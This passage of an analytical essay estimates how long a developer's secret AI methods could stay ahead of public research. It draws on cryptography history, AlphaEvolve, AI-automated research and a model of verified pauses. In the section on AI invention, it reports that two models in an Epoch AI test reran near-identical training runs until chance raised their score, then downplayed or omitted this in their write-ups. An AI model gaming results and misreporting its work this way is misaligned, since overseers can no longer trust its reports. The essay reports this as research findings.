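In each such case, the lead over rediscovery runs from the day the method first works inside the organisation to the day an outsider independently finds it. The secret itself can last much longer, because the holder may say nothing even after outsiders have caught up. Only the lead over rediscovery counts toward L, since the public baseline includes the method once an outsider has found it.

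### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Armed forces had to deliver, store and destroy huge numbers of these keys. In G-Research's *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024), Clifford Cocks recalls that the rising cost of managing keys led James Ellis to work on the problem in the late 1960s. Both men worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

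Ellis writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, himself included, thought secure communication without a shared secret was impossible, so nobody looked for it. He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone. Its unknown author proposed that the recipient of a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, and the two callers would need no key. Ellis wondered in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work similarly, and took a few minutes to prove that it could in principle. His internal report is dated January 1970.

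The proof relied on impossibly large lookup tables, and Ellis considered his own number theory too weak to find a practical version. Others at GCHQ tried and failed for nearly four years. Then somebody showed the problem to Cocks, who had just arrived from Cambridge with a mathematics degree, and he solved it. He wrote up his method on 20 November 1973.

In Cocks's method, the recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends the sender their product, N. The sender turns a message M into the coded message

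C = M^N mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. If P = 5 and Q = 7, then N = 35 and the message 2 becomes 2^35 mod 35 = 18. The recipient calculates 18^5 mod 7 and 18^3 mod 5, gets 2 both times, and so recovers the message. Finding the exponents 5 and 3 requires knowing P and Q. An eavesdropper who has only N would need to factor it, which is easy for 35 but impractical for a number hundreds of digits long.

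A couple of months later, Ellis's colleague Malcolm Williamson proposed another method, then a simpler one that lets two people agree on a key over an open line.

Researchers outside government were working on the same problem. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976, and in November they published a method of key agreement almost identical to Williamson's. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the RSA algorithm, of which Cocks's method is a special case. Diffie and Hellman did not know about GCHQ's work at the time, according to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a profile by the National Security Agency, GCHQ's American counterpart. GCHQ made its papers on the subject public on 16 December 1997.

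| Idea | GCHQ report | First public version | Lead over rediscovery | Time until GCHQ's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principle | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6.4 years | 27.9 years |
| Cocks's method (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years | 24.1 years |
| Williamson's key agreement | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months | 21.3 years |

The three-month figure for the lead in key agreement is too low, because Ellis says Williamson wrote the method up long after he thought of it. Williamson thought of it after January 1974, so the lead was at most 2.8 years.

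Cocks's method is the closest parallel to a secret training method, because nobody could use Ellis's principle until Cocks made it practical. GCHQ kept its secret for almost 28 years, but its lead in having a working method lasted only about 3.4 years.

GCHQ also made little use of its discovery of non-secret encryption. Williamson wrote in one of his reports, "I have come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption", and wanted help from someone who knew more number theory. Campbell reports in *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, a 1999 article for the Times Higher Education Supplement, that the encryption product GCHQ was selling by then was not based on its own discovery. A leading American designer of equipment for verifying arms-control treaties learned of public-key methods from *Scientific American*.

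These dates depend on GCHQ's own documents. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, complained to Campbell that GCHQ had released only electronic versions, which it could have altered. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography* reports that GCHQ later published Ellis's two papers from 1970. Diffie, who had the most to lose, accepted that GCHQ's claim was probably right in substance.

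### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA

In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher to protect messages between cash machines and a bank's computer. The US government adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, each of which mixes in part of the secret key. An attacker cannot trace one message far through the rounds, because the key bits are unknown.

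Differential cryptanalysis gets around this by tracing the difference between two messages. Let a and b be matching pieces of the two messages and k the piece of key that the cipher mixes into both. If ⊕ marks the positions where two strings of bits differ, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

and the unknown key drops out. Each round also passes the message through lookup tables called S-boxes, which turn six bits into four. Here the attacker looks for patterns. In DES's first S-box, one particular input difference produces the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs, when an even spread would give 2. With enough pairs of messages, the attacker can use such biases to work out the key.

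Don Coppersmith, who helped design DES at IBM, says in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and designed the S-boxes to resist it. For instance, no input difference could produce the same output difference in more than 8 of the 32 input pairs with that difference. The full cipher was public from the start, but IBM did not explain these choices. After talks with the NSA, the team kept quiet because an explanation would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

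Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli academics, began studying the technique in 1988. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without saying how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed. The lead was therefore about 16 years, or 14 counting Bert den Boer's 1988 attack on a different cipher, which used some of the same ideas. The NSA's lead may have been longer, since nobody outside the agency knows when it first had the technique.

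The IBM team disclosed its discovery soon after others rediscovered it. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, write that Coppersmith told them about it shortly before their book went to press, and that it had been secret for 18 years. GCHQ kept its secret ten years longer, but IBM's lead over rediscovery was almost five times as long as GCHQ's lead with a working method.

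### Why this lead lasted so much longer

Very few outsiders knew how to attack a modern cipher, which explains the difference better than complexity does, since both ideas fit on a page. Dickie George, an NSA official who had helped evaluate DES, said that in 1972 the agency basically had a monopoly on serious cryptographic expertise, according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). When the government first called for proposals for a standard, it received only a handful of requests for grants to study the problem. George credited DES with creating a civilian research community, because it gave outsiders something to try to break.

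People who had learned cryptography in secret work would not teach it to others. In *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology*, Konheim recalls inviting the mathematician Arne Beurling to speak at IBM. Beurling had broken a German cipher machine for Sweden during the Second World War, but he still would not discuss it some thirty years later.

A shortage of experts can't be the whole explanation, because civilian researchers then attacked DES for over a decade. Biham and Shamir describe a 1985 shortcut that worked on versions with up to seven rounds, and a 1987 attack that was nearly practical against eight. Nobody had published an attack on the full 16 rounds that was better than a method that halves the number of keys to try.

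These researchers may have missed the technique because IBM had strengthened DES, the cipher they were all studying. Even an attacker who knows the technique needs DES to encrypt about 10^14 messages of the attacker's choosing. Anyone who tried tracing differences through DES without knowing what to expect would have seen little sign that the approach was promising. FEAL, a Japanese cipher from the 1980s, was much weaker. Den Boer and Murphy each attacked versions of FEAL, and Biham and Shamir say that it motivated the first version of their attack. The secret seems to have ended when researchers got an easier target. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the order of events.

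Public-key cryptography had no such obstacle. The spread of computer networks made sharing keys a pressing civilian problem, and others found a practical version within ten months of Diffie and Hellman stating the idea publicly.

### AlphaEvolve inside Google

AI companies also use some methods privately before announcing them, and outsiders rarely learn for how long. Google's AlphaEvolve is an exception. It uses language models to propose changes to a computer program, scores each new version with an automatic test, and makes further changes to the best versions.

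Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the system of the same name on 14 May 2025 and reported that one of the system's discoveries, a rule for scheduling work in Google's data centres, had been in use for over a year. Google must therefore have had a working version by May 2024, at least 12 months before the announcement. Google ended the secrecy by choice, so it could have lasted longer.

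Outsiders copied AlphaEvolve quickly once they knew about it. They had a good starting point, since Google had published a simpler system of the same kind in 2023. *OpenEvolve* (2025) presented an open-source version six days after Google announced AlphaEvolve. One of Google's test problems was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. The copy reached 2.634, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635. However, *ThetaEvolve* (2025) gives 2.634 as the record before AlphaEvolve, so the copy only matched the earlier result.

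*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) beat Google's total that September, 2.63598 to 2.63586. Its scoring let circles overlap by up to 10^-7, while Google's allowed no overlap. This tolerance does not explain the improvement, because shrinking every radius by that much would lower the total by only 0.000003. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open system, matched or beat Google's reported results on five of nine problems.

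The secret saved Google little training compute. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do one of the calculations in Gemini, which cut the model's training time by 1%. That is an efficiency multiplier of 1.01, or about three days of public progress at g = 3. The data-centre rule freed up another 0.7% of Google's computing power. A system that searches for better algorithms could eventually find something much more valuable, but after more than a year of secrecy, the gains Google disclosed from this one were small.

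### How well cryptography predicts AI

Far more people are looking for the same ideas in AI than in the cryptography of the early 1970s, which Cocks remembers as a very private, small world. Thousands of AI researchers now start from the same published designs. If each research group has the same independent chance of finding an idea in a given year, ten times as many groups should find it in roughly a tenth of the time, and GCHQ's 3.4-year lead would shrink to about four months. Real groups are not independent, because they read the same papers and follow the same fashions. Several groups trying to reproduce o1, for example, wasted effort on tree search. More researchers should still shorten a lead considerably, and DeepMind's independent discovery of Chinchilla scaling shows that a secret can end this way.

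Testing an idea is much harder in AI than in cryptography. Ellis proved his principle in minutes, anyone can check Cocks's method on paper, and Biham and Shamir could break an eight-round DES in two minutes on a personal computer. A new AI training method may need a run costing millions of dollars before anyone can be confident it works. Most developers kept training dense models for years after Google published papers on mixture-of-experts models. Outsiders could also discard a method because its benefits appear mainly at large scale, much as codebreakers may have tried tracing differences through DES and given up. AlphaEvolve is an unusually easy case because a computer can score a circle packing almost instantly.

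If an idea takes a lot of compute to test, only a few rich companies can rediscover it. Academics who wanted to publish rediscovered GCHQ's and IBM's secrets, but an AI company may keep its discovery to itself, which would leave the public baseline unchanged.

Governments have had little success in stopping outsiders from publishing. The US government put a secrecy order on IBM's patent application for an earlier cipher in October 1973 and lifted it four weeks later. Konheim calls the order ludicrous because the inventor, Horst Feistel, had already disclosed the work. The NSA was "apoplectic" when Diffie and Hellman published in 1976, Hellman recalled in an interview quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets*, but by then their work was public. A state can keep its own researchers quiet, but it has much less power over outsiders who make the same discovery.

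Codebreakers also have a stronger reason than AI developers to stay silent. A method of breaking a cipher loses most of its value once the enemy hears about it and switches to a stronger cipher. When rivals learn of a training method, its owner loses the advantage over them, but the method still works just as well.

### What range the cases support

In the cryptography cases where nothing was released, leads with a working method lasted about 3 to 16 years, and Google had AlphaEvolve to itself for at least 12 months. For a single AI method in a state programme that releases nothing, one to six years seems a reasonable estimate. The lower half of that range is more likely because so many people are working on AI, except for methods that only very large training runs can reveal. A sixteen-year lead seems very unlikely, but the civilian attacks on DES show that an active research community can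 overlook a simple idea for over a decade.

These examples amount to only about two cases. GCHQ's three ideas came from one small team working on one problem, so they are closer to one case than three, and differential cryptanalysis is the second. Even if AI secrets lasted about as long as cryptographic ones, with only two cases to go on, there would be a one-in-three chance that the next secret outlasts both.

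The selection problem affects cryptography too. GCHQ and IBM revealed their secrets only after outsiders had made the same discoveries. Ellis wrote that he would mention only techniques that were already public, and Coppersmith refused to tell Biham and Shamir whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES his team had known. Any secret of either organisation that nobody has rediscovered would be missing from the record. The record is also biased in the other direction, because historians are more likely to write about a secret that lasted 28 years than one that lasted three weeks.

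These figures describe single ideas, but L has to cover all of a developer's methods. Setting L to sixteen years in M = g^L, with g = 3, would give an absurd multiplier of 43 million. GCHQ was ahead on its best ideas but behind on others. Ellis says nobody there anticipated a family of public-key schemes that Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented in 1977, though these proved weak. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, adds that the British never thought of digital signatures, which let anyone confirm who sent a message and are now one of the main uses of public-key cryptography.

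## Would a secretive developer's lead grow or shrink over time?

GCHQ had a working method of public-key cryptography in 1973 but did little with it, and outsiders caught up within four years. An AI programme that kept improving its secret methods might keep its lead for longer or extend it. Agreements between states can last many years, so a worst-case bound has to allow for the lead changing over that time.

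### Two rates of progress

Let gs be the secret developer's yearly gain in efficiency and gp the public's. At the start, the public needs M0 times as much compute as the developer to reach the same capability. After T years the developer's requirement has fallen by a factor of gs^T and the public's by gp^T. The new multiplier is therefore

M(T) = M0 × (gs/gp)^T

The lead grows if the secretive developer's rate of algorithmic progress, gs, is higher than the public rate, gp, and shrinks if it is lower. The lead cannot stay below 1 for long, because a developer that has fallen behind can adopt the public methods.

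Suppose gs = 5 and gp = 3. Over two years the multiplier grows by a factor of (5/3)², or about 2.8. If public research stops, gp is 1 and the multiplier grows by a factor of 5², or 25. A developer that started with a threefold lead would have a lead of about 8.3 times in the first case and 75 times in the second.

If public progress stops, a lead stated in years is meaningless because the public would never catch up. At the earlier rate of g = 3, a multiplier of 75 equals almost four years of progress.

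### Reading everything and returning nothing

A closed programme can read all published research and publish none of its own. Its yearly gain therefore comes partly from its own new discoveries, which multiply its efficiency by a, and partly from public discoveries that it did not already have. Let r be the part of the public's gain that only repeats what the programme already knew. If gains multiply, which is a simplification, then

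gs = a × gp / r

and the lead changes by a factor of a/r each year. The lead grows if the programme finds new methods faster than the public rediscovers its old ones. How fast the public progresses on everything else makes no difference, because the programme gets those gains too.

Suppose public algorithms improve threefold in a year, and methods the programme already had account for 1.5-fold of that. The programme then gains the remaining twofold from reading published work. It needs a further 1.5-fold from its own research to keep its lead, or 2.5-fold to improve fivefold overall (gs = 5).

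If public research then stops, this programme has no new published work to draw on, so its yearly gain drops from fivefold to 2.5-fold. Its lead grows about 6-fold in two years instead of 25-fold. The lead would grow 25-fold only if the programme could improve its methods fivefold every year without outside help.

| Situation | gs | gp | Growth of the lead in two years | A threefold lead becomes |
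|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public research is faster | 2 | 3 | 0.44 | 1.3 |
| Secret research is faster | 5 | 3 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| Public research stops, and the programme had relied on it | 2.5 | 1 | 6.3 | 19 |
| Public research stops, and the programme had not relied on it | 5 | 1 | 25 | 75 |

### What a closed programme could discover alone

Very few programmes could manage a fivefold gain on their own. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. On that assumption, a programme with a tenth of the public field's research compute would work at about a third of the field's pace. While the public field improved its methods threefold, the programme's own discoveries would add a gain of about 1.4-fold. A fivefold gain in the same period would take more than twice the public field's research compute, unless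 the programme used its compute much more productively.

A closed programme also has fewer people. Its researchers cannot ask outside colleagues which approaches have failed, and strict limits on sharing work internally would slow them further. Outsiders cannot correct its mistakes either, so it might waste compute for years on an error like the one DeepMind corrected in OpenAI's scaling rule.

However, the programme could build a lead partly from published ideas by testing papers that others neglect, as most developers once neglected mixture-of-experts models. The leading companies now publish less, though, so it would have fewer papers to draw on. Overall, a small closed programme would probably struggle to extend a broad lead, although one important discovery could keep it ahead for years if outsiders missed it.

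### Could a limit on compute stop secret research?

If new methods need large experiments, inspectors who restrict computing power would also restrict secret research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this idea on 36 pre-training methods used in Meta's Llama models or in DeepSeek-V3 and its predecessor. For each method, Barnett added up the computing power used for the experiments in the original paper and estimated the speed of the hardware.

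| Method | What it does | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | Underlies nearly all language models | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Simplifies normalisation | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model's memory over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
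| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

These amounts are small. A single A100 at its rated speed could perform all the operations in the Transformer paper in about a day and a half. Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no operations, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Their inventors had to show that the calculation ran faster on many chips, which did not require training a whole model.

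Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could still have developed under a compute cap. About half could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100s (Nvidia's successor to the A100), which fit in one server. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival states.

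New methods are requiring more compute. Among methods that needed a significant number of operations, that number grew 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used across the methods grew 2.1-fold a year. If both trends continue, a typical new method in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Inspectors would notice that more easily, though it is still 10 to 100 times less compute than developers used to train leading models in 2025.

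Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, most of the later work showing that a method also helps large models, post-training, and the private methods of closed companies. The research therefore used more compute than the totals show. But researchers with less compute would probably have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ideas sooner.

A count of methods also treats them all as equally valuable, but the most valuable one, the Transformer, was among those that took the least compute to develop. Its inventors used hardware about 1% as fast as eight H100s. But small experiments would not have revealed most of its advantage. Limited compute probably makes it harder for a secretive developer to recognise and use its best ideas, more than it keeps the developer from having them.

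A state setting a bound on a developer's lead therefore learns little about secret research from a cap on the largest training run. Inspectors would have to account for every experiment, including those run on a few servers.

### AI systems that do AI research

Automation could ease a closed programme's shortage of researchers. It could also ease its shortage of compute, if AI systems choose better experiments than people do. Secrecy could improve too, because the programme would have fewer staff who might leave or talk.

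In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research is done by AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff had done them, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role from 0 (none) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but none of it was fully autonomous.

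A company's own model supplied these ratings, and a share of tasks does not measure speed. If AI makes half of a team's work ten times as fast, the team finishes all its work only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produced code so quickly at Anthropic that human review became the bottleneck.

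Researchers who worked much faster would still have to wait for experiments. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), Redwood Research guessed that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. It put the equivalent figure in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at about eight times. Anthropic's statements implied roughly 40 times.

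The best direct evidence on overall pace comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at twice its previous pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

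A doubling of the pace of capability progress would imply a very high gs. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, which had been growing twelvefold a year, fourfold from compute and threefold from efficiency. Doubling the pace then means 144-fold growth a year, so if compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency must grow 36-fold. METR's estimate that the pace rose by a factor of 1.4 implies that efficiency grows about 8-fold, and its lowest estimate implies about 4-fold. The 36-fold figure is probably too high, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where targeted training can raise scores without a general gain in efficiency. But assuming gs = 5 no longer looks extreme for a leading company.

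In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, describing the purpose as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it knows things its competitors do not, although it had good reason to be overcautious.

### Better experiments, but few new ideas

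*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments. Its eight research tasks covered subjects such as selecting pre-training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them on one H100 for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the baseline. If a model took 20 hours to reach a score that the expert reached in 40, it had a multiplier of 2 on experimental compute.

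Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Since December 2025 the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models were reaching expert-level results sooner but were not yet going far beyond them.

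TasteVal's tasks are easier to automate than most research because each has a quick and reliable score. In a smaller test on four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, and the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. TasteVal also supplies the research problem, so it does not measure the ability to pick a good one.

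An AI model that classified 540 of the final submissions found no component that was new to the literature. About 1,600 other experiments from the best runs contained none either. Most successful submissions combined known techniques. The human experts also combined known techniques and invented nothing new in these short projects, so the result does not show that AI systems are worse than people at invention.

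A test by Epoch AI is better evidence on that point. Two models each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a post-training method (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Human researchers had recently published one called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither model had seen the paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by adapting older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they played this down or left it out in their write-ups.

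Newer models that probably knew SDPO from their training data did better but still did not fully match the original result. This suggests that carrying out an idea is also still difficult. However, the test covers only one method, and the two models that had to invent their own method were no longer the newest when Epoch AI published.

Other evidence shows that AI agents are weak at open-ended work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents completed all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's latest tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one test, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),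 models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

In late 2026, automation seems to speed up the many small improvements much more than it raises the chance of another breakthrough like the Transformer. This makes a secret lead easier to build for whoever has the strongest models and the most chips to run them. Epoch AI notes that this could widen the capability gap between the richest companies and the rest, even if the gap in compute stays the same.

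A state programme without a leading model of its own is in a weaker position. Using a foreign company's model would mean sending its secrets to that company's servers, so it would have to run open-weight models on its own chips. If those models are six months behind the best one and TasteVal's three-month doubling applies to them, their multiplier on experiments is a quarter of the best model's, or about 0.6, which means they choose experiments less efficiently than a human expert.

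Outsiders could not easily tell which kind of programme they faced. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on voluntary disclosure by companies, and a developer running a secret programme would disclose nothing.

### The same months, a larger multiplier

If research goes twice as fast, a year brings what used to take two, so g rises from 3 to 9. A lead of a given number of months then represents more compute:

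| Lead | g = 3 | g = 9 (twice the pace) | g = 27 (three times the pace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3 | 5.2 |
| 12 months | 3 | 9 | 27 |

But faster research should also help outsiders rediscover a secret sooner. If rediscovery took half as long, a twelve-month lead would shrink to six months, and the multiplier would be 9^0.5 = 3, the same as before. The multiplier rises only if secrets last more than half as long as before, which seems likely. Faster experiments do not make staff change jobs twice as often, and the time between finishing a model and releasing it depends partly on safety tests and commercial decisions.

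When progress speeds up on both sides, any difference in the rates also changes the lead faster. If gs = 5 and gp = 3, doubling the pace squares these rates to 25 and 9. The lead then grows by a factor of 7.7 in two years instead of 2.8.

If only the secretive developer speeds up, its lead becomes both longer and more valuable. This could happen if a company's internal model were much better than anyone else's. How long secrets lasted in earlier years would then be a poor guide to the multiplier.

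### Why a pause shortens the time to respond

The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. Gan studies what happens when two rival countries pause together and one may secretly resume.

In his model, capability runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader covers this distance in 18 months. The other country, the follower, starts six months behind. Each month it gains

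own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

where the last part is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Gan sets δ so that diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap a month, which makes it the source of 81% of the follower's initial progress.

If the leader stops advancing, the follower closes the gap quickly at first. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own research, which is slow. It therefore takes 12 months to catch up, although it was only six months behind.

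During an agreed pause, both countries stop research on capability but keep adding chips. In the example, compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly restarts its research while the leader remains paused, the capability gap is the same as on the first day, but the follower has more compute and closes the gap sooner. This would take 12 months if it restarted at once, 8.6 months if it restarted after a year and 5.7 months if it restarted after two. The leader's response window, the time it has to discover the breach and act, therefore shrinks as the pause continues, even though neither country has visibly advanced.

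Gan then asks whether inspections can keep both countries honest. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month. Their chance of missing it throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). A country they catch ends up in the race, so cheating does not pay if

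2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw)

which requires m to be at least 0.383/w. A shorter window therefore needs more intensive monitoring. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so m cannot exceed 0.056. Both conditions hold only while the window is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause, and after that voluntary cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

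The date depends heavily on numbers that Gan chose for illustration:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower's window for answering a secret advance by the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
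| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never |
| Both countries commit to the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The example also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that being overtaken, even briefly, is a decisive loss. But if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36-month pause, the leader still reaches the end of the scale first, in month 39.6. Even with the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence in the model, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. As long as research capacity grows during a pause, a later breach leaves less time to respond. That conclusion is more reliable than the specific date in the example.

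Gan's formula bases catch-up time on chips, but secret methods would have a similar effect to more chips. A rival that has as much compute as the leader, is six months behind and learns nothing from the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up at the start of a pause. If secret methods made the rival's research compute three times as effective, it would need only 2.7 months.

Freezing the number of chips would halt progress only if methods also stopped improving. Experiments are largely training runs, so a country that made its methods four times as efficient each year could quadruple the number of experiments it runs on the same chips each year. That matches the yearly growth in compute that Gan assumes. By Barnett's figures, the country could do some of the research behind those improvements on a few servers.

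## How many years of secret gains should a worst-case bound assume?

Suppose inspectors confirm that a rival used 10^25 FLOP to train its largest model. To set a worst-case bound, an analyst must then choose g, the yearly gain in efficiency, and L, the number of years the rival's methods could be ahead of public ones. A reasonable L is one year for a company that releases its best models, 18 months for a company that holds them back, and three years for a closed state programme. These allowances do not cover a single large breakthrough, which needs a separate factor.

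### From declared compute to a bound

The declared 10^25 FLOP has to include the compute used to train any larger model that the rival distilled its own model from, or the bound will be too low from the start.

Estimates of past progress support a central value of 3 for g and a cautious value of 10. The bound on effective compute is then 10^25 × g^L.

A multiplier is easier to judge when converted into years of ordinary growth in computing budgets. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses a figure of 4.1 from their work. At fivefold growth, a multiplier M equals log M / log 5 years of growth. At fourfold growth, each period in the table would be about a sixth longer.

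| g | L (years) | Multiplier M | Bound on effective compute (FLOP) | Equivalent growth in compute (years) | Compute limit that keeps effective compute below 10^26 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 0.3 | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 × 10^25 | 0.7 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 1.0 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.0 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 0.7 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
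| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10^26 | 1.4 | 10^25 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 32 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 2.1 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,000 | 10^28 | 4.3 | 10^23 |

With a multiplier of 27, the rival's model would be as good as one that a developer using public methods could train after two more years of normal growth in its compute. g matters as much as L, since 18 months at g = 10 gives a slightly larger multiplier than three years at g = 3.

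The last column shows how much a cautious assumption restricts honest parties. Drafters who allow for three secret years at g = 3 must set the limit at 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek used for R1. At g = 10, the limit falls to 10^23 FLOP, about a fortieth of R1's compute.

### Three allowances

A company that sells its best models soon after training them gives competitors something to copy with every release. The capability lag of open-weight developers, corrected for their smaller budgets and for distillation, suggests that the leading companies' methods are six to ten months ahead. A worst-case bound for such a company should round this up to one year. Six months is a plausible estimate but too low for a worst case.

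The estimate of a six-to-ten-month lead is based on the leaders having about ten times their followers' compute. If they have only three times as much, the lead could be two years, so an analyst who cannot estimate that ratio precisely should add a year to both company allowances.

A company that holds back its best models extends its lead by the length of the delay. OpenAI kept GPT-4 unreleased for about seven months, the longest known delay for a leading model. Adding that to the upper estimate of ten months gives 17, which supports an allowance of 18 months. Two other cases are consistent with this allowance, since GPT-4's architecture had no open-weight equivalent for about 16 months and Google used AlphaEvolve internally for at least a year before announcing it. There is no evidence on what would happen if a company withheld its best models for several years, which would make it closer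 to a state programme.

For a closed state programme, the choice of L is mostly a matter of judgement, because no outsider has measured such a programme's lead in AI. The nearest precedent is GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography, where it had a working method about 3.4 years before outsiders did. A single AI method might stay secret for one to six years, but L should be well below six years because outsiders will rediscover some of a programme's methods early.

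The programme's own research capacity also limits its lead. With a tenth of the public field's research compute, its own discoveries would multiply its algorithmic efficiency by perhaps 1.4 a year. Even if outsiders rediscovered nothing for three years, the lead would reach only about 2.8, slightly less than one year of public progress at g = 3. To reach 27, the programme would have to make discoveries as fast as the whole public field and keep them all to itself for three years. Three years is therefore a generous assumption for a small programme and about right as a worst case for a very large one.

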